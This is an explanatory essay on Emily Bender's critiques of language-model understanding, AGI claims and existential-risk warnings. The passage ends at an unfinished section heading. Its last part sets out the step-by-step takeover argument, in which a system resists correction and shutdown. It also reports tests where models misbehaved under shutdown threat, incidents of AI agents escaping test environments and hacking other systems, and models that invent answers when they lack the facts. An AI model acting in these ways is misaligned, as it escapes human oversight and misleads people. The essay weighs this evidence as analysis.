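# Emily M. Bender's critique of claims about AGI and existential risk from AI

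## Who is Emily Bender, and what did the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argue?

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the claims that companies and researchers make about artificial intelligence (AI). She is best known for *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper she wrote with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the risks of large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. She has since argued against both people who promise that AI will soon match human intelligence and people who warn that it could end humanity. She makes this case most fully in *The AI Con* (2025), a book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

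Bender's field is grammar. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she wrote her Stanford doctorate on sentences in African American English that leave out the verb "to be", and she has worked in industry, writing a grammar of Japanese for software. Much of her later research concerns computational grammars, which are sets of rules that a program can use to work out the structure of a sentence. In 2002 she and two colleagues presented the Grammar Matrix, an open-source starter kit for building such a grammar for a new language, and she later used it for Wambaya, an Australian language. She has directed her university's professional master's programme in computational linguistics since 2005. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, she does not consider herself an AI researcher. The same profile mentions the "Bender rule", her demand that researchers name the language they work on, so that results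 for English are not mistaken for results about language in general.

This background helps explain her objections. A linguist who builds a computational grammar spells out how strings of words correspond to meanings, but a language model is trained only on the strings.

### Language models, AGI and existential risk

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In training, it receives a passage with the next word hidden and gives every candidate word a probability. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct word slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the program can write by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Older models used about five preceding words to make each prediction. The Transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017,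 can use far longer passages and keeps improving as developers add parameters and text. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion in early 2021. Later chatbots are still based on prediction, but their developers added further rounds of training, for instance on people's ratings of answers.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ and this is part of the dispute. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People who think AI poses this risk typically argue that a system might be impossible to stop if it were more capable than its makers and pursued aims they did not intend.

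### Costs, and a figure that was wrong

The 2021 paper, subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", presents an argument based on a survey of other people's findings and reports no new experiments. Bender and her colleagues start with energy use and financial cost. They write that only rich institutions can pay to train the largest models, and that researchers who compete on accuracy alone have little reason to economise. In one example, a gain of 0.1 points on a standard scale for machine translation cost about $150,000 in computing.

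The environmental argument in "Stochastic Parrots" is mainly that the people who benefit from language models are not the people most harmed by their emissions. Well-off English speakers get the voice assistants, while climate damage falls first on people such as the inhabitants of the Maldives, or the 800,000 people in Sudan whom floods had recently hit. Nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The argument does not depend on any single number, but it does require the emissions to be large enough to matter, and "Stochastic Parrots" relied on an estimate that proved badly wrong.

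Bender and colleagues took their emissions figure from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing). They wrote that these researchers had trained a Transformer with "neural architecture search", an automated search through many possible designs, and had estimated the emissions at 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about five tons a year. Strubell and colleagues had not run the search themselves, but had used published details to estimate the emissions of a search at Google. Google's team had reported 979 million training steps. Training a full-size Transformer takes 300,000 steps, or 84 hours on eight processors, so they treated the search as equivalent to about 3,260 full trainings, or 274,120 hours. They multiplied this by the power draw, by 1.58 for cooling and other overheads,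 and by average American emissions per kilowatt-hour to get 626,155 pounds, or 284 tons, about what five cars emit over their lifetimes. Their estimate for one ordinary training of the same model was 192 pounds.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), published a month after "Stochastic Parrots", reported that the real figure for the search was 3.2 tons. Google's team had tried out designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best ones. Missing this made the estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation, and Google's more efficient chips and data centres widened the gap to 88 times. Most of the correction's authors worked at Google, including Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research. But Emma Strubell had suggested additions to it, and Patterson and his co-authors wrote that Bender and colleagues had raised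 "several legitimate issues".

Patterson and colleagues also put the training of GPT-3 at 552 tons, nearly twice the 284 tons they had just refuted. They added that four large Google models together accounted for less than 0.005 per cent of the company's yearly energy use, so in 2021 a sceptic could fairly call training emissions small, but they grew quickly. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), including Strubell, cite company reports of 1,248 tons for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 for Meta's Llama 3 family. For Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, Stanford HAI (2026) gives an estimate of 72,816 tons, about what 17,000 cars emit in a year. "Stochastic Parrots" was careless to repeat the 284-ton figure, which was wrong for the search it described, but the figure was also far lower than what training a leading model would soon emit.

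### Data, research effort and meaning

Bender and her colleagues examine whose writing ends up in the hundreds of gigabytes of text that developers collect from the web. Internet users are disproportionately young and from rich countries. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where, in a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Harassment drives some groups off the big platforms and onto smaller sites, which data collectors are less likely to reach. The makers of one large collection filtered out every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly sexual ones, which removed pages by gay and transgender writers along with the pornography.

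"Stochastic Parrots" argues that the size of a training dataset does not guarantee its diversity, which seems right. It also claims that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the English data than in the population. The evidence for that is thinner. The Reddit survey, for example, describes the people who shared links, not those who wrote the linked pages. The paper's practical concern is "documentation debt", which means datasets so large that nobody can describe their contents afterwards. The paper also warns that a model keeps the language of the year its text was collected, while movements such as Black Lives Matter change how people talk.

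"Stochastic Parrots" also questioned how the authors' own colleagues were spending their research effort. In its sample of papers from three leading conferences since 2018, about 26 per cent cited BERT. Much of this work measured how well models did on tests of language understanding. The authors thought the scores meant little, because other researchers had shown that models were exploiting accidental cues in the test questions. They also drew on a 2020 paper by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller, best known for its story of an octopus that imitates messages it does not understand. That paper argued that a language pairs form, the observable marks or sounds, with meaning, which is what a speaker uses them to communicate, and that the training data contain only form. If that is correct, doing well on the tests may bring nobody closer to software that understands language,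 and the work takes time from other methods and from languages with little written text.

The phrase "stochastic parrot", which made the paper famous, comes from its discussion of how readers interpret text. People make sense of what they hear by forming a picture of the speaker, including what that person believes and is trying to say, and they do the same for writers they have never met. Out of habit, they also do this with a language model's output, although "Stochastic Parrots" argues that there is no intention behind the words. Readers therefore supply some of the coherence themselves. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance.

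Several harms follow if people take such text at face value. It can pass on stereotypes from the training data. Extremists could fill a message board with invented sympathisers, a use other researchers had already tested with GPT-3. Fluent wording can also hide mistakes. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. This happened before the large models existed, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence that those models caused harm. The authors are troubled that in all these cases no person or organisation answers for the truth of the words.

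### What the authors recommended

Most of the advice concerns planning. Researchers should weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before they start, report energy use, and collect only as much text as they have the budget to document. They should hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why, and consult early with people the system might hurt. The authors wanted the field to back away from "ever larger" models, and they called imitation of human behaviour a "bright line" that requires researchers to understand the consequences first. But they did not ask anyone to give up the technology. They describe automatic captions for deaf people as a real benefit of language models, and consider how to keep it while limiting the harm from synthetic text, for instance by watermarking. Bender asked in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper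 that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020): "How do we get the benefits of this while mitigating the risk?"

### The dispute at Google

Seven people wrote the paper and four signed it: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru. According to the acknowledgments, an employer had required some authors to remove their names. Bender (2022) later credited the other three, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, in the talk *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*.

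Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that in late November 2020, after the authors had submitted the paper to a conference, Google executive Megan Kacholia ordered Gebru to retract it or remove her own name and those of her team members. Gebru's manager read her objections from a document he had been told not to send her. She offered to remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the work and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave after making arrangements for her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia turned down the offer and ended Gebru's employment sooner than Gebru had proposed, citing the message to the list.

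Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Platformer published her email to the list and Dean's email to his staff in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had given the company's reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer work on energy efficiency and on reducing bias. Gebru wrote that she had told the policy and public relations staff about the paper before starting it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment, and that in two months those departments had only asked for updates. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Fortune (2020) reported that both sides agree her departure followed the request to withdraw the paper.

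Dean had a point about the emissions estimate, as the correction he later co-wrote showed. But that correction did not exist yet, and authors can fix this kind of error in revision. Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was open to adding references to the draft, which already had 128.

Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and fired her on February 19, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and taken confidential documents out of the company. People inside Google told Simonite that she had used a script to retrieve notes about alleged discrimination from her work email. Many of the AI researchers who passed around the draft paper at the time found little remarkable in it.

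### What the paper claimed about AGI

The "extreme harms" that "Stochastic Parrots" mentions come from software that convincingly imitates people. AGI and human extinction are not part of its argument. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its March 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, although the paper is about other dangers. Bender and her colleagues treat general language understanding as a legitimate long-term goal and do not argue that machines could never achieve it, but they doubt that ever larger language models will lead to it.

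The claim in "Stochastic Parrots" that bears on AGI is that language models succeed only in "tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". How much this rules out depends on how many tasks are of that kind, which the paper does not estimate.

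## Do language models understand, and does it matter for what they can do?

Bender's view that language models succeed only at tasks of form goes back to an argument she published the year before "Stochastic Parrots". In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a program trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". By "a priori" they mean that this follows from what meaning is, so no amount of extra text would change it.

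### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. Communicative intents are the things people try to achieve by speaking, such as getting someone to open a window. Each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression e with an intent i that a speaker can use it to convey. They define understanding as recovering i from e. The same expression can go with many intents. For example, "It's cold in here" may be a complaint or a request to shut the door.

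They also define conventional meaning, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs an expression with the part of its meaning, s, that stays constant in every use. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent. The listener works out that meaning, then infers the intent from it using knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", English supplies only the name, and the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

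Intents concern the real world, or an imagined or abstract one, so they lie outside language. Conventional meanings also depend on something outside language, because they must give people a way to test whether a sentence is true. A language model's training data contains only expressions, and Bender and Koller conclude that this is too little information for a learner to work out which intents or conventional meanings go with them.

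The 2023 paper *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* makes the obvious complaint that such systems fail to understand by definition. That is fair, but the argument it criticizes also contains a factual claim. People write with intents, and their text carries traces of those intents and of the world they live in. How much a learner can reconstruct from these traces depends on the statistics of the text, so a definition can't settle it.

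### The octopus and the Java programs

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and he learns to predict how B will answer A. One day he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A's messages, pretending to be B.

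The octopus manages small talk, because it only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B's turned out. The octopus has never seen rope or a coconut, so he gives the kind of reply B used to give to similar-looking messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied with this, but only because she makes sense of it herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because he cannot connect her words to any objects.

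A real language model is trained on far more text about bears than two islanders would ever telegraph. Bender and Koller reply that quantity is irrelevant. People constantly have new things to say, so an octopus with no grasp of meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This dichotomy between memorising and understanding seems too strong to me, because a pocket calculator does neither and still handles sums that nobody has typed before.

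Bender and Koller's other main example is the programming language Java. The meaning of a Java program is the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the valid Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They agree that this test is ridiculous, which they attribute to the training data not including what the programs mean.

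Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn Java's meaning from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It isn't clear why this would be necessary, since a model has to predict the output to predict the next symbol in a unit test, so ordinary training already rewards it for working out what the program does. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) treats a mathematical version of this case. It shows that statements about which expressions are equal are enough to learn the meaning of some languages in which an expression has the same value everywhere. If the value depends on context, the problem can be impossible for any computer.

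### Lacking meaning and failing at tasks

Claiming that language models lack meaning is different from predicting that they will therefore fail at certain tasks. In the philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, a person answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle granted that the answers might be perfect but denied that anyone in the room understood Chinese. Bender and Koller go further and hold that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) describes their claim as being that complicated enough questions would necessarily expose the octopus.

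Bender and Koller also discuss translation systems that researchers had begun to build from separate collections of text in two languages, with no sentences paired up. If these became as accurate as ordinary systems, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. This reply could protect their thesis about meaning from any success, because anyone can decide afterward that the task never needed meaning, but then the thesis predicts nothing. A fairer test uses tasks they named in advance.

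### From "three plus five" to the Riemann hypothesis

Bender and Koller tried two tasks on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. When prompted for help fending off a bear with some sticks, its outputs included punching the bear with one stick and running to the store, and strapping the sticks to one's chest. When prompted to continue "Three plus five equals", it produced seven, six, ten and five in separate attempts, and once no number. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

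The prediction about arithmetic failed almost at once. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, weeks before the conference at which Bender and Koller presented their paper. GPT-3 was a pure language model in their sense, trained only to predict text. In OpenAI's tests, it got every two-digit addition right when the prompt included worked examples, and about 77 per cent right without any. With examples, it also got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of those three-digit problems and found 17, so memorising cannot explain the result. But GPT-3 did much worse on longer numbers, which suggests it had not learned a general method.

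GPT-3 was also erratic on everyday questions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes how a critic named Smith asked whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. GPT-3 answered that there was nothing to worry about. On further tries, it answered that it depended on whether Smith had a TV, that it was not safe, and that it was safe. Smith concluded that such programs do not know what any of the words mean. Current chatbots rarely fail on questions like this, and they generally give sensible advice about bears.

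The arithmetic example looked dated by 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026) explains it in simple terms in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The hypothesis says that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number this would produce by not much more than the square root of n.

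The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community declared "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

There have been other such successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four. Counterexamples, which a machine might be expected to find by searching, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over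 the past decade.

Many of the other results came from OpenAI, which published work on 372 problems in October after posing about 4,000 to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three results and others had needed repairs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, and two papers that used it, in "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems. One could still call this recombining existing text, since the ingredients were in print, but it is hard to defend the claim that the model did so "haphazardly", as the definition of a stochastic parrot says.

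A defender of Bender could reply that Lean works purely on form. It checks strings of symbols against rules, which doesn't require knowing what a prime number is, so perhaps proving the Riemann hypothesis was also a task of manipulating form. This reply is consistent, but it removes most of what made the thesis interesting. If manipulating form is enough for the hardest problems in mathematics, then "it only manipulates form" is no reason to think that a system can't do an intellectual task. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, in which Bender and Koller treated arithmetic as an external world into which a system must interpret language.

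Mathematics may still be an unusually favourable case, because a model can get immediate feedback from a checker on whether it is right. The gap between form and meaning does reappear at one point, because somebody has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's results.

Some mathematicians have a different complaint about understanding. The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof, and De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs should give people insight. Those are good reasons to want a better proof, but they don't count against a language model's ability to find proofs.

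### What researchers find inside the models

None of this proves that the models have meaning, and some philosophers and cognitive scientists instead dispute the definition of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. The word "unicorn" refers to nothing, and most people who know what a quark is have never had one pointed out to them. If they are right, a model could acquire much of meaning from text, and researchers would need to examine how its internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has.

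Bender and Koller had anticipated something like this. They accept that people talk about abstract and hypothetical worlds, but they refuse to equate meaning with relations among forms, because that leaves out what people use language for. I doubt any experiment can decide which of these things should be called "meaning", but experiments can show whether a system trained only on form picks up information about what that form represents.

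In the best-known case, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small Transformer on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games of Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only about 0.01 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained probes, small programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, and these could tell which squares held which colour of disc. When the team altered that activity to flip a disc, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using the information.

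This resembles the Java example, since a list of moves does not include the board, just as a program does not include its outputs. The network could recover the board because the board determines which moves can come next. Language constrains the world much more loosely, so the Othello result refutes the general principle that form reveals nothing beyond itself, but it does not show how much ordinary text reveals. A later analysis on LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), found that the network pieced the board together from many local rules of thumb rather than a single procedure.

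Researchers have since found comparable structure in commercial models. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas as an intermediate step toward the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento.

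*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) comes closer to Bender and Koller's own definition because it tests for intent. Each message presents one of sixty objects and ends in the same words, but some openings merely share the object while others ask for criticism. A probe had to tell the two intents apart in wordings that were not in its training data. The paper's full title states its finding that models represent communicative intent "more reliably than they act on it". A sceptic can fairly answer that the openings also differ in form, and that recognising a request is only a small step towards recovering everything a speaker might intend.

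Other evidence bears on the claim that the octopus could not pick out a coconut. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the internal representations that models build from text can be matched to those other models build from images, closely enough for the text versions to retrieve the right visual concepts. Words that people use in similar ways seem to name things that look or behave alike, and both kinds of model learn this pattern. But if researchers need labelled examples to make the match, those labels supply some of the connection to the world that the octopus lacked.

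### Training on more than text

Much of this evidence concerns systems that no longer fit the premise of the 2020 paper. Bender and Koller use "language model" for a system trained only to predict strings, and they say explicitly that their argument does not cover training on data that goes beyond form. Developers now use several kinds of such data. Captioned photographs connect words with things. People's ratings of a chatbot's answers show whether a reply served its purpose, which is information about intent. Bender and Koller accept much cruder signals, such as a listener's eye movements, as useful sources of such information.

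Running code supplies the outputs that were missing from the Java example. A proof checker can do the same for mathematics if developers reward a model for proofs that pass. Bender told TIME that anyone who thinks a system can learn what its training data lacks is "expecting magic". By that principle, today's models could learn a good deal that the octopus could not.

Bender's conclusion does not carry over to systems that learn from more than text, although one could say she was vindicated because developers had to add something. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) still finds limits on what any system can infer about intended meaning from text alone, but observes that the most capable models no longer learn that way. To show that current systems lack meaning, Bender would also need to argue that ratings, images and test results connect them to the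 world too weakly. That may be true of ratings, since people can reward an answer for sounding right. It is less plausible for test results, since a program either runs or crashes.

### Underclaiming and guessing

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, whom Bender and Koller thank in their acknowledgements, warned that researchers were citing the pair's argument as if it were a finding about the performance of particular models. One paper cited the impossibility of learning meaning from form and then proposed a new training technique to help, though the model would still be trained only on form. Bowman also objected to papers that presented the failures of outdated models as current. He argued that people who underestimate these systems will be badly prepared for the harm the systems can do.

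Some evidence still supports Bender, most clearly that some leading models readily make things up. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it had reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

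One would expect a high rate from a system that produces plausible text whether or not it has the facts. But the range from 4 to 59 per cent suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model, and is not an inevitable result of learning from form. Lindsey and colleagues found a possible mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model's internal activity favours declining to answer, but recognising a familiar name suppresses that default. When the model recognises a name but lacks the facts, it invents them.

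The figures give stronger support to Bender's practical warning that the fluency of a text is a poor guide to whether it has any basis. The warning also applies in mathematics. Aaronson noted in November that several AI proofs had needed retracting, but none that had Lean certificates.

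## Why does Bender reject warnings that AI could end humanity?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It warned of machine-made propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace people. More than 31,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk.

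The letter's first sentence attributes "profound risks" to systems with "human-competitive intelligence" and cites twelve works, including "Stochastic Parrots." Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that citing a paper meant only that its authors endorsed that one sentence. But Bender and her co-authors didn't endorse it, because it assumes a kind of intelligence that their paper denied language models have.

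Bender responded to the AI moratorium letter on Twitter and in a post to policy makers about what she called "#AIhype". According to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, she agreed that AI labs were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was about to. She worried instead about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the environment and to the supply of reliable information.

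The four listed authors replied together on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traces the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". In passages quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they supported some of the letter's proposals but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals, and they described the race to build larger systems as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

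Bender and the letter's signatories wanted some of the same things. Like "Stochastic Parrots", the letter proposed watermarks for synthetic text. It also called for a step back from "ever-larger" models, a phrase close to the paper's own. But Bender rejected the letter's reason for stepping back.

In July, Bender (2023) rejected journalists' frequent description of this quarrel as a split between "AI ethics", which studies harms such as discrimination, and "AI safety", which studies how to keep powerful systems under control. Her title, *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, means that the two camps were never one group that later divided.

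She and Hanna made a fuller case that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Together with chapter 6 of *The AI Con*, it amounts to four claims:

1. There is no good evidence for the scenarios in which AI destroys humanity.
2. Warnings about these scenarios are a form of hype, because they present AI as inevitable and enormously powerful, just as the industry's promises do.
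3. The warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does and from the people responsible for it.
4. Regulators should therefore set the warnings aside and deal with present harms.

Bender's argument depends mostly on her claim about evidence. If extinction were a serious possibility, it would be reckless to ignore the warnings just because they suited a company's marketing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay responding to a similar argument by the editors of *Nature*, argues that the bar for taking a risk seriously should be low when the possible disaster is this large.

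### Is there any evidence?

In Scientific American, Bender and Hanna complain that "AI doomers" rely on junk science from corporate laboratories. Their examples include Microsoft's paper on "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI's claim that its systems solve problems not found in their training data. Nobody outside OpenAI could check that claim, because the company would not describe the data. This objection was fair in 2023, but it has less force now that models have solved many open problems in mathematics, whose solutions could not have been in the training data.

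The main argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on those reports, however. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out step by step:

- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may pursue something else.
- Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and acquires resources, so a capable system will probably try to do both.
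- A system that can improve its own design might become far more capable in a short time.
- When people notice the problem and try to correct the system or switch it off, it will resist.
- If it is much better than they are at planning and persuasion, it will probably succeed.

They also describe a risk from misuse, in which AI helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so this account comes partly from the side Bender criticizes.

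Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's neural networks, take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. Hinton left Google in 2023 largely to speak about it freely. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. A poll is weak evidence about something that has never happened, but a regulator who can't judge the arguments directly has reason to listen when the people who build the technology are this worried.

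In 2023, nobody had seen a model resist being switched off, and Bender could reasonably call the whole chain of events behind these warnings speculative. In 2025 and 2026, developers began testing parts of that chain by giving models a task, a threat of shutdown and an opportunity to misbehave, and some models misbehaved. There have also been unplanned incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

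The best answer on Bender's side is that people built those environments and gave the agents their tools, so these are failures of corporate security. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, recommend the article "Models Don't Go Rogue", which disputes that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". Even if the models did escape, hacking another computer is far short of killing everyone, and the steps about runaway self-improvement and unstoppable superiority remain untested. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios first "thin" and then "nonexistent". "Thin" is still defensible for the evidence about extinction itself, but "nonexistent" is too strong because several of the early steps now have some support.

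### Two sides of the same coin

In chapter 6, Bender and Hanna call boosters, who promise great benefits from AI, and doomers "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that AI is inevitable, will be powerful and autonomous, and will turn out well "if we play our cards right". In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said more briefly that both groups think AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will solve all our problems or kill us all. Saying that a product could kill everyone also presents it as very powerful.

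Goudarzi (2023) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both men continued to build the technology. When the BBC asked Bender in 2026 about companies that warn about the dangers of their own products, she saw a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

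Bender's account of the people who give these warnings fits some of them poorly. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, now with about 134,000 signatures, demanding a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. People who thought superintelligence inevitable would have little reason to ask for a ban, and most of the signatories have no product to sell. Frightening legislators is also a risky way for companies to avoid regulation, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of what they sold.

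Bender can reply that her claim concerns the effect of the warnings, whatever the motive, since sincere people can spread hype too. The pause letter is a good example. It refers to the disruption that AI "will cause" and calls for giving society time to "adapt", and the four authors objected to this language. But the letter also cites human cloning as a technology that society had halted, so it does not tell readers to resign themselves to whatever AI brings.

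Treating warnings as advertising overlooks that a warning can make a technology sound powerful and still be correct, as when a chemist reports that a new explosive could level a city. Whether a warning is hype depends on whether it goes beyond the evidence, so the coin metaphor can't replace an argument about the evidence.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a historical reason for grouping boosters and doomers together, arguing that both draw on a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* describes transhumanism, the project of transforming humans through technology, as the bundle's "backbone". Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future, ties the bundle's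 themes together. Gebru and Torres connect these ideas to eugenics. Torres told Popular Science that longtermists had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, billionaires believed them, companies started building it, and the same movement then panicked at the speed of progress.

But the origins of a belief do not show whether it is true. The label also groups people who want to build AGI as fast as possible with people who want to ban it. And the thesis does not explain well why Hinton and Bengio are concerned, since they came to the issue after decades of work on neural networks. It better explains why so much private money went into this particular risk, and that funding would matter even if the risk were real.

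### Do the warnings distract people?

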